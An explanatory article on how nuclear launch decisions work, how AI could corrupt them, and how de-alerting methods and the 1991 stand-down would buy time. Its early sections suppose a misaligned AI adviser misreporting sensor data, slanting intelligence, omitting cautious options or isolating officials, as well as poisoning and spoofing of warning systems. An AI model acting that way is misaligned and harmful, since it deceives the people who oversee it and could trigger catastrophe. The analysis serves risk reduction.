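# De-alerting and no-first-use as defenses against AI-induced nuclear launch

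## How nuclear launch decisions work and where AI could corrupt them

De-alerting and no-first-use were proposed before modern artificial intelligence as ways to make nuclear war by mistake less likely. De-alerting would take missiles off the high alert some states keep them on, so that nobody could fire them within minutes. No-first-use is a promise never to be the first to use a nuclear weapon. Both proposals are directly relevant to AI because nuclear-armed militaries are adopting it. An AI system that gave a leader a false warning, or bad advice about a real one, would do the most damage when the leader had the least time to check.

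Nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) comprises the sensors, networks, people and procedures that link a warning to a launch. Shanahan (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Command and Control*, reports that the US Air Force alone has more than 100 separate NC3 systems. Hays (2026), in *On the Precipice*, writes that the American system must ensure that the weapons always work when the president orders their use and never work otherwise. The president has sole authority, which means he or she can give that order without anyone else's consent.

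A government that believes missiles are on their way can launch on warning, which means firing its own missiles because sensors report an incoming attack, before any warhead has exploded. It can instead ride out the attack, which means waiting until the warheads hit or the report proves false before deciding whether to retaliate. According to *Prove It Before You Use It* (Falcone, Rodriguez Cefalu and colleagues, 2023), the United States adopted a launch-on-warning option in 1979 because it feared that a Soviet first strike could destroy its land-based missiles and command posts before they could respond.

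The United States calls its version "launch under attack". The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Reducing the Risk of Nuclear War* objects to the name because it implies that the president would know the attack was real, which nobody can know until nuclear explosions confirm it. Hays uses the term only for a response that follows the first detonations. American war plans contain options for both launching and waiting, and the government deliberately leaves adversaries unsure which it would choose.

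### How many weapons stand ready

The world held about 12,187 nuclear warheads in January 2026, most of them in storage or awaiting dismantlement. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), the annual count for the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), estimates that states had deployed 4,012 of them with missiles and aircraft, and that a little over half of those, 2,100 to 2,200, were on ballistic missiles at high operational alert.

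Nearly all the alert warheads belong to Russia and the United States, with smaller numbers in France and Britain. China and India may have begun to put a few warheads on alert occasionally. China has traditionally stored its warheads apart from its missiles and still stores the great majority that way, but Kristensen and Korda think it may have placed up to 34 with operational forces. It is also building an early-warning system. All these figures are estimates, and they have become harder to check because New START, the last treaty under which Russia and the United States exchanged data on their deployed strategic forces, expired in February 2026 without a replacement.

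### Thirty minutes from launch to impact

Land-based missiles fired from Russia would take about 30 minutes to reach the United States. Much of what outsiders know about the American response comes from *A Rebuttal of the U.S. Statement on the Alert Status* (Blair, 2007). Blair held that Russian procedures and deadlines were very similar to American ones.

The first signal comes from satellites with infrared sensors, which pick up the hot exhaust of a rocket while its first stage burns. The Union of Concerned Scientists allows three minutes for this detection. A second kind of sensor, usually ground-based radar, should then confirm the attack by detecting a different physical effect. Specialists call this rule dual phenomenology.

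Crews in an American warning centre now have three or four minutes to say whether the signal is real. Blair reports that events such as satellite launches, missile tests, sunlight glancing off clouds and wildfires trigger this assessment almost daily. The crews nearly always dismiss them. In the two most serious American false alarms, crews took eight minutes to sort out contradictory data, and their superiors removed them from duty for taking too long.

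If the crews judge that an attack may be under way, an emergency conference connects the president with the defense secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, and with Strategic Command, the headquarters in Omaha that runs US nuclear forces. The duty officer there describes the attack, the available responses and their expected consequences. According to Blair, this briefing lasts about 30 seconds; the Union of Concerned Scientists says it lasts no more than a minute. A military aide stays near the president at all times with a briefcase that holds the war plans and communications equipment. To order a strike, the president picks an option and proves his identity with codes from a card that he carries or keeps nearby.

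His window for that choice is typically twelve minutes, in Blair's account.

The order then goes out as a short encrypted message. In the underground launch centres, crews compare its codes with those in their safes, enter the number of the war plan, unlock the warheads and turn their keys. They fire their Minuteman missiles one to two minutes after receiving the order. Submarine crews need about twelve minutes, but they are under less pressure to fire before impact because an attacker cannot easily find them at sea. Nobody can call a missile back or destroy it in flight.

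The longer of these figures add up to 20 minutes: three to detect, four to assess, one to brief and twelve to decide. Falcone and colleagues report that planners set aside at least five more for the launch sequence. That makes 25, and the five left before the missile arrives have to cover assembling the conference, the officers' own discussion and any confusion. A missile from a submarine near the coast may arrive in about 15 minutes. Detection, assessment, briefing and the launch sequence would still take twelve or thirteen of those, leaving the president two or three minutes to decide.

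Estimates of how long the president has to decide range from almost nothing to twelve minutes, and some published figures look larger. The estimates differ partly because they measure different periods. The 25 minutes given by Falcone and colleagues includes detection, assessment and communication as well as the decision, while Blair's twelve minutes is for the decision alone in a typical case. The Union of Concerned Scientists, relying on a 2015 commission chaired by James Cartwright, a former head of Strategic Command, treats twelve minutes as the maximum and expects the real figure to be much lower. The other differences come from assumptions about the attack, mainly where the missiles are launched from and whether they are aimed at the president.

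US officials have denied that the president would be rushed. In October 2007 Christina Rocca, then the US representative at the Conference on Disarmament, said that US forces had never been on "hair-trigger alert" and that their posture gave the president as much time to decide as possible. Blair wrote his rebuttal to these remarks. The sentences he disputed give no alternative timetable, so the disagreement is less about how many minutes the president has than about how that time limit affects a person. The most telling account of that effect comes from George Lee Butler, who commanded US strategic forces in the early 1990s. He said the system was built in a way that "powerfully biased the president's decision process toward launch" before the first warhead arrived. A president can still decline to fire, but would have to go against a procedure that everyone else on the call has rehearsed.

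### Error, misuse and misalignment

The Union of Concerned Scientists distinguishes between accidental, unauthorized, and mistaken launches. An accidental launch results from a technical fault. An unauthorized launch is deliberate but lacks a presidential order. A mistaken launch is one the president orders in response to an attack that is not happening.

Most of the famous safeguards work against the first two. Two-person rules, sealed codes and electronic locks on the warheads establish that an order is genuine, but not that the information behind it was true. A mistaken launch passes all these checks, so an AI system could cause a catastrophe without access to the launch controls.

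AI could contribute to such a mistake in three ways. It could err, producing a wrong output that nobody intended, because of poor training data or an unfamiliar situation. People could misuse it, either by using AI to deceive a rival's warning system or by tampering with the AI that the rival relies on. Or the AI could be misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its developers did not intend, and deceive its users to achieve them. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) makes a similar distinction. It treats flawed judgement and hostile manipulation as new forms of the old danger of war between states, and the loss of human control over AI as a different kind of danger.

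The distinction matters for any reform that works by giving decision-makers more time. An error usually produces a transient false alarm, which further checks soon expose because nothing sustains it. A human adversary or a misaligned AI could attempt sustained deception, maintaining the false information and adapting it as people try to verify it. Twenty extra minutes may be plenty to expose a transient false alarm but help little against sustained deception.

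### Four places where false information could enter

The earliest point at which AI could corrupt a launch decision is the **sensor data**, the raw signals from satellites and radars. An AI filtering these signals could fail much as any other faulty filter does, by mistaking a natural heat source for a rocket or failing to recognise a missile it has never seen. Falcone and colleagues give the example of a model trained heavily on known Russian and Chinese missiles, which might misread a new North Korean one. AI could also be misused for spoofing, which means inserting false data to hide real missiles or invent imaginary ones. Falcone and colleagues expect a major nuclear power to prefer hiding missiles, since that would make a real first strike more effective. They think a weaker state or a terrorist group is more likely to invent them, to push two other countries into war. A misaligned AI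 with access to the sensors' software could in principle do either without any government behind it.

It is hard to tell from outside how vulnerable the sensors are. In 2013 the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, found that most systems related to US nuclear forces had not been fully assessed for vulnerability to cyberattack. Much of the equipment has changed since then, and replacing analog parts with digital ones has fixed some vulnerabilities and introduced others.

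**The fused assessment.** Fusion, the merging of many streams of data into one judgement, is among the jobs for which militaries most want AI. A radar screen shows an operator whether an object is there, but a fusion model may show only a verdict of "attack" or "no attack". As long as no real attack comes, the model will be right every time it reports "no attack", and its users will learn to trust it to detect a real one, even though it has never had to. Psychologists call this tendency to accept a machine's output too readily automation bias.

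An adversary could exploit that trust by poisoning the model's training data. A misaligned model could exploit it more simply, by misreporting what the sensors showed or how sure it was. Either would weaken dual phenomenology, which is designed to protect against a fault in one kind of sensor and protects much less if a single piece of software interprets both kinds. Hays also asks, without claiming to have an answer, how much weight data from the newer satellite networks should carry in a fused picture. The existing warning satellites have passed a strict certification for nuclear use, but many of the newer, cheaper ones have not.

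**Intelligence and advice.** Under official American policy, the assessment behind a launch under attack covers the apparent intent of the attack and the international situation as well as the warning data. If a week of intelligence reports has described an enemy preparing to strike, an ambiguous signal looks like confirmation to warning crews. False intelligence introduced days before any missile alarm, when nobody feels rushed, can therefore distort how the alarm is interpreted.

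Shanahan, a retired US general, worries more about AI influencing the intelligence a president receives than about automated launch. Analysts might use a language model for a routine task, and its output might end up in a wider assessment that reaches the president with no sign that AI had shaped it. Shanahan considers even advanced language models too brittle and opaque for intelligence work that supports nuclear decisions, so error alone could do harm. People could also misuse AI to target particular officials with tailored disinformation. A misaligned AI adviser could slant its account of the enemy's intentions or omit the cautious option. The president's sole authority to order a launch increases the danger, because only one person has to be persuaded.

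**Communications between leaders.** In a crisis, a call to the other capital may be the best check on a false warning. Someone could use AI to fabricate a statement in the voice of a president or a general, which Shanahan lists among the likely uses of deepfakes. Simpler failures could arise in the network itself. Hays warns that software that reroutes messages to keep them flowing under attack might bypass or isolate people who ought to be in the conversation. If this happened by mistake, leaders would lose time and those people's judgement. A misaligned AI that controlled the routing could do it on purpose, and cutting off one sceptical official might matter more than any forged message.

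Across all four points, the evidence is strongest for error, since early-warning systems have a long record of errors even without AI. Misuse would be a small extension of what people already do with spoofing and deepfakes. Misalignment is the most speculative of the three in a nuclear setting, but existing checks also offer the least assurance against it, because designers built them to guard against faults and human enemies.

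### What is known about AI in nuclear command

American air-defence computers were already processing radar data in the 1950s, and by the 1970s satellites used automatic recognition to pick out missile plumes from background clutter. It is still unclear how far machine learning has spread from detection tasks like these toward the launch decision itself.

Published accounts seem to disagree about whether AI is already used in NC3. Shanahan wrote in September 2025 that there was no evidence of any state intending to put AI directly into its NC3 systems or its formal decision procedures. Participants at a February 2026 roundtable, summarised in the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026), took it as given that AI was already part of some NC3 components. Kristensen and Korda likewise consider it clear that AI contributes to many such systems. Most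 of the disagreement disappears once we specify what the AI does. Kristensen and Korda assume that it mainly does support work: predicting when equipment will need repair, running training simulators and routine monitoring of the forces. Hays finds no explicit American decision to use AI where officials assess an attack or choose a response. Strategic Command has said, however, that it will use AI to "enable and accelerate human decision-making", which could include those uses.

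Less evidence is available on countries outside the United States. For *AI in Chinese, Indian and US Nuclear Postures, Norms and Systems*, Saalman (2026) had to rely largely on technical journals, news and industry reports. Her survey lists radars and early-warning platforms among the Chinese equipment with AI functions. In India, she finds signs of AI mostly in missile manufacturing and in conventional systems that could later take on nuclear roles.

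The Arms Control Association's *“Human in the Loop” and Nuclear Weapons Use at a Glance*, last reviewed in July 2026, records commitments to human control from the United States, Russia, China, Britain and France, and similar statements from India and Pakistan. The Trump administration renewed the American commitment in May 2026, promising to keep a human "in the loop" for informing and executing the president's decisions. No two of these governments have agreed on what the words require. China's most recent white paper refers to human control over "relevant" weapons systems without singling out nuclear ones, although its leader had done so in a joint statement with President Biden a year earlier. The pledges also leave open the risk that AI corrupts the assessment behind a launch decision, because a human who relies on that assessment but decides alone is still fully in the loop.

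There is a serious case that AI would make early warning more accurate. Hays argues that well-designed systems could better distinguish real missiles from space debris and solar reflections, and that clearer data would give more people more time to confer. Saalman finds the same hope among some Chinese scholars. A 2018 Tsinghua University report said that better reconnaissance gives distrustful governments more credible information about each other, and a Dalian Maritime University academic wrote in 2022 that AI could make early warning more reliable and reduce misjudgement.

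AI can probably learn to recognise the false alarms that warning centres see all the time, because satellite launches, test flights and wildfires supply thousands of real examples of harmless signals. There are no examples of a real nuclear attack, so developers must train on simulations, which are only as good as the intelligence about enemy missiles used to build them. A deliberate fake is even harder to recognise, because whoever makes it will design it to differ from the signals the model has learned to dismiss. AI could therefore reduce the number of everyday false alarms while making the few that remain more convincing to the people who receive them.

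Leaders also might not get to keep any minutes that AI saved. Participants at the February roundtable feared that faster analysis would shrink the time for judgement, communication and correction, and one panelist pointed out that slowness can itself calm a crisis. SIPRI's *Pragmatic approaches to governance at the AI nuclear nexus* (2025) lists both better warning and faster decisions among the effects of AI on nuclear forces, though only better warning is clearly good.

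The concern about AI and nuclear launch is based on where present trends lead and on how little time the decision process allowed even before AI. No misaligned AI is known to have attacked a nuclear warning system, and no state has announced that it lets AI decide whether an attack is real.

### Three reforms

De-alerting is a reversible change, usually physical, that lengthens the time needed to launch a nuclear weapon, so that even a leader convinced by a false warning could not act on it immediately. No-first-use is a pledge to use nuclear weapons only in response to a nuclear attack, which would rule out a first strike based on intelligence or advice that an enemy was about to attack. Measures to lengthen decision time would change plans and procedures but not the missiles themselves, for example by deleting the options for launch on warning, so that the president could wait for proof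 of an attack.

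## Methods of de-alerting and how quickly each can be reversed

American crews need a minute or two to fire a Minuteman missile. De-alerting could lengthen that to hours, days or months, depending on the method. The EastWest Institute's *Reframing Nuclear De-Alert* (2009) gives the usual definition, which covers only reversible, physical changes that significantly increase launch time. Requiring the changes to be reversible and physical excludes several policies that sound similar.

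Arms reduction is permanent, because a state cannot bring back a destroyed missile and silo in a crisis. A de-alerted missile stays in the war plans, and its owner keeps the right to re-alert it. Karas (2001), in *De-alerting and De-activating Strategic Nuclear Weapons*, points out that the same technical step can serve either purpose. In the 1990s American and Russian negotiators planned to "deactivate" missiles due for destruction, and the Americans preferred to do this by removing the warheads, which is also a way to de-alert. Reductions leave the remaining missiles as ready to fire as before. Podvig (2006), in *Reducing the risk of an accidental launch*, compared the forces of 2005 with hypothetical forces of 500 warheads a side and concluded that both countries would probably still keep the option to launch on warning.

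Detargeting changes where a missile would go without delaying its launch. In 1994 Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin agreed to stop aiming strategic missiles at each other's countries. In *Taking Nuclear Weapons off Hair-Trigger Alert*, Blair, Feiveson and von Hippel (1997) wrote that commanders could reload the old coordinates within seconds, and that a Russian missile fired without a target would automatically switch back to its wartime one. In *Reducing Alert Rates of Nuclear Weapons*, Kristensen and McKinzie (2012) wrote that reloading would take minutes. They also quote Strategic Command's reason for not objecting, which was that detargeting had "no deterrent or war fighting impact".

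A government could also leave its weapons untouched and change only its war plan, for instance by deciding not to launch on warning. Podvig objects that leaders could reverse such a decision "in real time" if a warning looked serious enough. In *De-alerting Strategic Forces* (2008), Blair thought that if planners deleted the options for prompt launch and massive attack, and detargeted the missiles in more than a cosmetic way, retargeting would take many hours and restoring the old procedures many days. The two disagree less than they seem to, because Podvig had in mind a political decision that leaves the launch machinery in working order, while Blair wanted to remove the plans and data that a quick launch needs. Blair gave these changes only a qualified recommendation because other countries could hardly verify them.

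### The safety switch in the silo

The simplest physical method uses a switch that every Minuteman silo already has. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Simple Method for Taking U.S. Land-Based Nuclear Missiles Off High Alert* (2015) places the switch in an underground equipment room next to the missile. A worker turns a key and pulls out a pin, which opens a circuit so that a launch command can no longer ignite the first-stage motor. The two launch officers, in a control centre several miles away, can still monitor the missile. Maintenance crews do this for their own safety whenever they enter a silo, and call it "safing" the missile.

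To undo this, two maintenance workers and two guards must travel to the silo, go down and reset the switch. The launch officers then verify a test of the system.

Estimates of how long it would take to change the alert status of the whole missile force range from half a day to four days. In 1994, Strategic Command said that it would need about four days for its 580 missiles. A history of Strategic Air Command, its predecessor, records that crews needed no more than two days to safe 450 older Minuteman II missiles in 1991, after President George H. W. Bush ordered them off alert. That figure comes from a real operation, but it covers only taking missiles off alert. Blair, a former launch officer, estimated that crews could re-alert 450 missiles in "about one-half day".

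Blair's published calculation allows an hour for preparation and travel, an hour and a half at each silo, and nine minutes to drive to the next one. The time at each silo includes an hour's wait for the security plug in the entrance hatch to open. He assumed two teams for every ten missiles, or 90 teams in all. At that pace, about 90 missiles would be ready after two and a half hours and all 450 after about nine. Ten teams working round the clock at the same speed would take four days to ready 580 missiles. The number of crews could therefore explain the gap between the estimates. Ninety teams of four would require 360 trained people on call.

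In a false alarm, the two and a half hours needed to ready the first missiles matter most, because any real attack would have landed long before then, and its absence would show that the alarm was false.

A rival government would find the switch hard to check. Inspectors could visit a sample of silos, but crews could reset the switches as soon as the inspectors left. Karas suggests monitoring disabled missile parts in general with remote sensors on the silo doors, provided that nobody can reach the part without opening the door. The Minuteman switch does not meet that condition, because crews reach it through a separate hatch. Blair claimed only "a modest degree of verification" for this method.

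### Missing parts and buried lids

Crews could instead disable or remove something the missile needs to fly. Karas estimates that cutting the power to a missile, or disabling its guidance or ignition system, would take hours or at most days to reverse. Removing the guidance set might take as long to reverse as removing the warhead. Blair and colleagues report that Russian experts in the 1990s were considering removing the battery that powers the guidance system in flight. The experts were also considering replacing the missile's pointed nose cone with a flat-faced cover, which would shelter the warheads but prevent the missile from flying.

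An inspector can see that a part is missing, but would need detailed knowledge of the missile's design to be sure the part had no backup. Small parts are also easier than warheads to put back unnoticed. Blair and colleagues thought engineers could develop electronic seals that would report over an encrypted satellite link if anyone put the part back.

A cruder method is to block the silo lid. Russian lids are hinged and driven open by high-pressure gas, so without the device that generates the gas, crews would need a large crane to open them. In *De-alerting of Nuclear Retaliatory Forces*, Garwin (1997) proposed burying silos under 20 metres of earth, which bulldozers would take some hours to clear. Sensors on the heap would send an authenticated signal every minute or so to confirm that nobody had disturbed it. The time needed to uncover a whole force's silos would depend on how many bulldozers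 were nearby.

Karas raises several practical objections. Crews would have to clear the lid whenever maintenance required opening it, which would be expensive for Russia's ageing missiles. A fake heap would look the same as a real one in satellite photographs. An enemy could also delay re-alerting by destroying the cranes and bulldozers with conventional bombs.

### Warheads stored apart from missiles

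Separating warheads from missiles produces the longest delays. Karas estimates that putting warheads back would take hours to days for one missile and weeks to months for tens or hundreds. He also cites an earlier estimate by Blair that the United States would need years to reload its entire land-based force, because the Air Force had so few transport vehicles, warhead bays and trained crews. A government that expected to re-alert could shorten this delay by adding vehicles, bays and crews.

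The delay also depends on where the warheads are stored. Blair proposed keeping them near the missiles at first. The United States would put 225 Minuteman warheads in otherwise empty silos next to the 225 silos holding the unarmed missiles. Each submarine would carry missiles in 11 launch tubes and warheads in another 11. He expected re-alerting to take days to weeks under this arrangement, and weeks to months if the warheads were moved to central depots on land.

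Warhead removal is the easiest method for another state to verify. The first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty (START I) let inspectors check how many warheads a missile carried, and Karas thought the same inspections could confirm that it carried none. He saw little point in also monitoring stored warheads, since a state could hide spares elsewhere. *Ballistic Missile Silo Door Monitoring Analysis* (Edenburn and Trost 2000) compares the cost and effectiveness of several ways to monitor the missiles. Now that New START has expired, Russia and the United States would have to negotiate new inspections.

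Russian experts in the EastWest Institute's 2009 project considered warhead removal the main way to de-alert and dismissed the alternatives as ineffective, unverifiable or technically unfounded. But they also objected to warhead removal, arguing that missiles without warheads could not deter anyone. Russian critics had earlier objected to the cost. Karas quotes the analyst Vladimir Belous, who calculated in 1997 that each of Russia's 19 missile divisions would need secure storage for 180 to 200 warheads, at several million dollars a site. Karas was not entirely persuaded, because Russia had already agreed to deactivate most of those missiles.

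### Mobile launchers, submarines and bombers

Russia carries some of its land-based missiles on trucks and parks them in garages with sliding roofs, so that crews can raise and fire a missile without driving out. Blair and colleagues suggested altering the garages to prevent this, or disabling the launchers so that repairs would take at least a few hours. Blocking the roof alone would achieve little, because a launcher that can drive out can fire from the road. Disabling the launcher is more effective, but Karas argues that it should still be able to drive away and that its crew should be able to repair it in the field. Otherwise an attacker could destroy it in its garage.

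Verification brings a similar conflict. Sandia National Laboratories' *De-Alerting Strategic Ballistic Missiles* (1999) warns that monitoring that revealed a mobile launcher's location would make the launcher easier to attack. The United States has no mobile land-based missiles, so it could not offer Russia a matching step.

A submarine's crew would do most of the work of re-alerting it. According to Blair and colleagues, about half the American missile submarines at sea in 1997 were traveling to their launch stations on "modified alert". Their crews needed about 18 hours to remove the flood plates from the launch tubes and finish the other tasks required for full alert. Blair and colleagues proposed keeping most submarines on modified alert for the whole patrol. Blair later added that the submarines could sail without "inverters", electronic devices that the Navy installs on the launch tubes.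 The campaign group Global Zero, in its reply to the Trump administration's 2018 nuclear policy review, called for a delay of 24 to 72 hours. Since all the crews can work at the same time, re-alerting the whole fleet need not take much longer than re-alerting one submarine.

American crews could also remove the missiles' guidance systems and store them on board, but Russian crews cannot reach their missiles from inside the submarine. Another option is to keep submarines at least a day's sailing from any point where their missiles could reach their targets. But removing warheads increases a missile's range, so Garwin suggested replacing any removed warheads with ballast.

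Karas found no plausible way for another state to verify the alert level of a submarine at sea, but a submarine's position is easier to check. In Garwin's scheme, the verifying state would ask about a particular submarine, which would then have 30 minutes to rise to communication depth. At a set moment it would receive a coded satellite signal and immediately rebroadcast it. The rebroadcast would reach different satellites at slightly different times, and the verifying state could calculate the submarine's position from those differences. Each check would briefly reveal the position of only one submarine.

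De-alerting a bomber means unloading its weapons, and American and Russian strategic bombers have been off alert since the early 1990s. Kristensen and McKinzie estimate that ground crews could reload American bombers within a few days. Fully arming all of them would take longer, because in 2012 the Air Force kept only a few hundred of its roughly 1,300 bomber warheads at the bombers' bases. The Air Force went further with the B-1B, removing it from the nuclear mission in 1997, but kept a plan to return it to nuclear duty within six months, a process that Russia could easily have seen.

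### The methods compared

The table lists methods from the quickest to reverse to the slowest, and includes detargeting for comparison. Methods with a wide range are ordered by the earliest time a weapon could be ready. Not everyone would call all of these steps de-alerting. On the EastWest Institute's scale, a weapon that crews can fire within hours is on "medium alert", and only one that needs a long period, such as weeks, is "de-alerted".

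| Method | Who must undo it | Time for one weapon | Time for the whole force | Can another state verify it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detargeting | Missile commanders, by computer | Seconds | Minutes | Hardly |
| Safety switch in silo | Maintenance and security team at each silo | About 2.5 hours | Half a day to four days | To a modest degree |
| Disabled mobile launcher | Crew at the garage or in the field | At least a few hours | Depends on number of crews | Only with frequent inspections |
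| Blocked or buried silo lid | Crane or bulldozer crews | Some hours | Depends on number of machines | Yes, with inspections or sensors |
| Disabled power or guidance | Maintenance crew at each silo | Hours | Hours to days | Partly, because of possible backup parts |
| Submarine on modified alert | Submarine's crew | 18 to 24 hours | About the same | No |
| Submarine out of range | Submarine's crew | A day or more | About the same | In principle, by checking its position |
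| Unloaded bombers | Ground crews | Up to a few days | A few days, longer for a full load | Largely |
| Warheads in neighbouring silos or tubes | Warhead-handling crews | Days | Days to weeks | Yes |
| Warheads in central depots | Transport and warhead-handling crews | Days | Weeks to months, perhaps years | Yes, but a few hidden warheads matter more |
| Bomber removed from nuclear role | Air force | Up to six months | Up to six months | Yes |

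### Plans for whole arsenals

The main proposals combine several of these methods. Blair and colleagues wanted the United States to de-alert first, without waiting for a treaty. It would store the warheads of its 50 MX missiles, which carried ten each, and disable about 500 Minuteman IIIs at the safety switch. It would also replace its most powerful submarine warheads with weaker ones and keep every submarine on patrol at least 24 hours from being able to launch. They expected Russia to respond by immobilising many of its silo missiles, disabling its truck launchers for at least a few hours and accepting the same 24-hour delay for its submarines. Up to 576 American warheads and between 128 and 400 Russian ones would remain hidden at sea. Blair and colleagues thought most of the work would take a year or two.

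Blair's 2008 plan spread the work over about six years. The United States could immediately use the safety switches and withhold the inverters, which he expected to put most of its forces about 24 hours from launch. Moving warheads into neighbouring silos and tubes would take one to three years, and moving them into depots would take four to six. He would use depots only if inspectors could account for every warhead and the other major nuclear powers joined, because a state that secretly kept a few weapons could destroy a rival's entire stockpile if it were stored in a handful of places.

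Karas judged each method by whether the other side could see it, what it would cost, whether it would disrupt arms talks, whether the weapons would survive an attack, and whether both sides could re-alert equally fast. He found that none convincingly met all five criteria. He said this result depends on how strictly one applies the criteria, which depends on how much nuclear deterrence one thinks a country needs.

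Podvig thinks verification is the wrong test for a measure meant to prevent mistakes. If a country has disabled its missiles, it cannot launch them by accident, whether or not anyone else knows. He proposes that both countries keep their entire forces off alert most of the time and conceal when they return them to alert. An attacker could then never be sure of finding the missiles disabled. He admits that this would probably require new technical methods. Garwin held the opposite view, that taking weapons off alert helps only if the other side can tell reliably when they are going back on.

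Podvig is right that disabling a country's missiles protects against its own mistaken launch on a false warning, even if the missiles' status is secret. But secrecy removes a useful check on whether the warning is true. As Karas observes, commanders who reliably knew that the other side's missiles were off alert would have more reason to think an alarm was false. They would therefore have reason to doubt an AI system that reported a surprise attack by missiles they knew were disabled.

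### Physical delay and its limit

Suppose a president wrongly believes that enemy missiles will land in ten minutes. The president can waive a rule that requires waiting for proof, but if crews must first drive to the silos and wait an hour for each hatch to open, no order can get the silo missiles off the ground in time. This physical delay works even if nobody sees through the deception. The open circuit in the silo also blocks a false launch command sent through a corrupted network. Detargeting offers no such protection, since software can restore the targets.

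Official readiness times may not show how much of a delay is physical. NATO requires its nuclear-capable fighter aircraft in Europe to be able to go on alert within 30, 180 or 365 days, depending on the unit. Yet Kristensen and McKinzie note that at some bases the bombs lie in vaults a few metres below the aircraft. The requirement sets the longest time a unit may take, and a unit in a hurry might be much faster. A delay meant to guard against a deceived leader has to be measured by the shortest time in which crews could reverse it.

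If a government de-alerts only half its missiles, a deceived leader can still fire the other half, which is why Podvig wants to de-alert the entire force.

De-alerting also leaves the leader's authority intact. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *A Method for Taking Nuclear Missiles Off Hair-Trigger Alert* (2015) presents it as an advantage that a president could take the Minuteman force off alert simply by giving an order, but a president could order it back on alert just as simply. Crews would carry out that order in good faith, and the missiles would then be minutes from launch again. Someone trying to provoke a launch by deception would have to sustain it for two and a half hours to get past the safety switch, and for days or weeks if the warheads were in storage.

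Karas thought an accidental nuclear war would most likely start with a false warning during an international crisis, when governments might already have re-alerted their weapons. False intelligence could persuade a leader to re-alert days before a false alarm, removing the delay that was meant to prevent a mistaken launch.

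## De-alerting in practice since 1991

In the autumn of 1991, the American and Soviet leaders each ordered hundreds of missiles off alert, eight days apart, though no treaty required them to. President George H. W. Bush went first, in a television address on 27 September. He ordered all strategic bombers to stand down from alert, along with every land-based missile that the United States was due to give up under START I (George H.W. Bush Presidential Library, 1991). He and the Soviet leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, had signed that treaty two months earlier. It allowed seven years for the cuts, but Bush did not want to wait. Historians call his orders, and the Soviet and Russian responses, the Presidential Nuclear Initiatives.

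An attempted coup in Moscow that August had pushed Bush to act. Blair and colleagues write that for three days the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff held the power to launch Soviet nuclear weapons. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *When the Nuke Plan Changed* (2011), officials in Washington were at first unsure who held it. Bush's aides put the package together in about three weeks. Bush told Gorbachev on the day of the address that the United States would go ahead however the Soviets replied.

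### The stand-down

The fullest record of what happened next is the official history by Strategic Air Command (1991), which then ran the bombers and land-based missiles. The defense secretary signed the order the next morning. Crews at twelve bases began unloading bombs and cruise missiles from the roughly 40 B-52s and B-1s that the command kept armed and ready to take off. Launch officers removed control panels and codes from their underground centres so that nobody could send a launch order to the 450 Minuteman II missiles. George Lee Butler, who later criticised the pressure on presidents to launch, led the command. At 2:59 that afternoon, about 20 hours after Bush began to speak, he heard that all the bombers and Minuteman IIs were off alert.

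Over the next two days, maintenance crews visited all 450 silos and set the safety switch in each. They finished near Stockett, Montana, at the silo where the first Minuteman had gone on alert in 1962. Removing the panels and codes had taken only hours because the launch officers were already sitting next to them, and putting them back would presumably have been about as quick. The physical delay came from the visits to the silos. President George H. W. Bush gave the order, although the Union of Concerned Scientists' 2015 paper on the safety switch credits it to his son, George W. Bush, who did not become president until 2001.

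Gorbachev replied on 5 October. According to Blair and colleagues, he ordered the deactivation of more than 500 land-based missiles and six missile submarines, promised to keep his strategic bombers at low readiness, and confined the Soviet Union's rail-based missiles to their bases. The American stand-down also covered the missiles on ten Poseidon submarines. Both countries withdrew thousands of short-range nuclear weapons from their armies and navies. When the Soviet Union dissolved that December, Russian president Boris Yeltsin took over Gorbachev's promises and added to them.

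These were promises without deadlines or inspections. The United States acted quickly, removing its short-range weapons from South Korea by the end of 1991 and from its ships by the middle of 1992. Outsiders found it harder to establish what Russia did. Air & Space Forces Magazine cites reports that Russian forces did not withdraw some of their short-range weapons until 1996 or 1997. Russian officials said in 2000 that they would finish destroying the warheads that year, but this was still unconfirmed in 2011.

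The bomber stand-down has lasted, even after a B-52 flew across the United States in 2007 with six nuclear cruise missiles that nobody realised were on board. The Air Force responded by assigning its B-52 squadrons in turn to six months of purely nuclear duty, according to Kristensen and McKinzie, but did not resume keeping armed bombers ready for take-off.

Other parts of the initiatives did not last. Bush had proposed that both countries eliminate all land-based missiles with more than one warhead, and the START II treaty of 1993 required this. Russia abandoned the treaty after the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty in 2002. Russian submarine patrols, which Yeltsin had said he was cutting by half, dwindled to none in 2002, more because of a lack of money than because of policy. In 2012 the Russian navy announced that it would return to constant patrols, and crews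 of truck-mounted missiles nearly doubled the time they spent in the field.

### How far the precedent carries

Blair cites 1991 as proof that "wholesale de-alerting" is feasible. The events of that year do settle some practical doubts, because they showed that a president can order de-alerting without negotiating first and that crews can complete it within days using equipment they already have.

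But every American missile involved was already due to be retired under START I. The 450 Minuteman IIIs and 50 MX missiles that the United States was keeping stayed on alert, so it could still launch on warning. J. D. Crouch, a Pentagon official who briefed reporters on the government's 2001 nuclear review, told them that de-alerting usually meant "taking off alert the weapons platforms that you have decided to retire".

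Kristensen and McKinzie point out that Crouch's definition does not fit the bombers, which stayed in service. That makes the bombers the better precedent, though a limited one. Only about 40 had been on alert, and Strategic Air Command could have the bomber force ready again within 24 hours. Bombers also put less pressure on a president than missiles do, because they can take off on a warning and turn back if it proves false. Standing them down therefore did less to prevent a mistaken launch than standing down missiles in silos would.

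One of Bush's requests may have worked against its purpose. He asked the Soviet Union to confine its mobile missiles to their garrisons, where he said they would be "safer and more secure". By 1997 the train-mounted missiles were still confined to base, and Russia could afford to send only one or two regiments of truck-mounted missiles into the field at a time. Blair and colleagues considered the missiles parked in garages even more exposed to attack than those in silos. Partly for that reason, Russia kept some of them ready to launch on warning from their garages. Confining missiles to garrison can therefore leave them on high alert, and may increase the pressure to fire them early.

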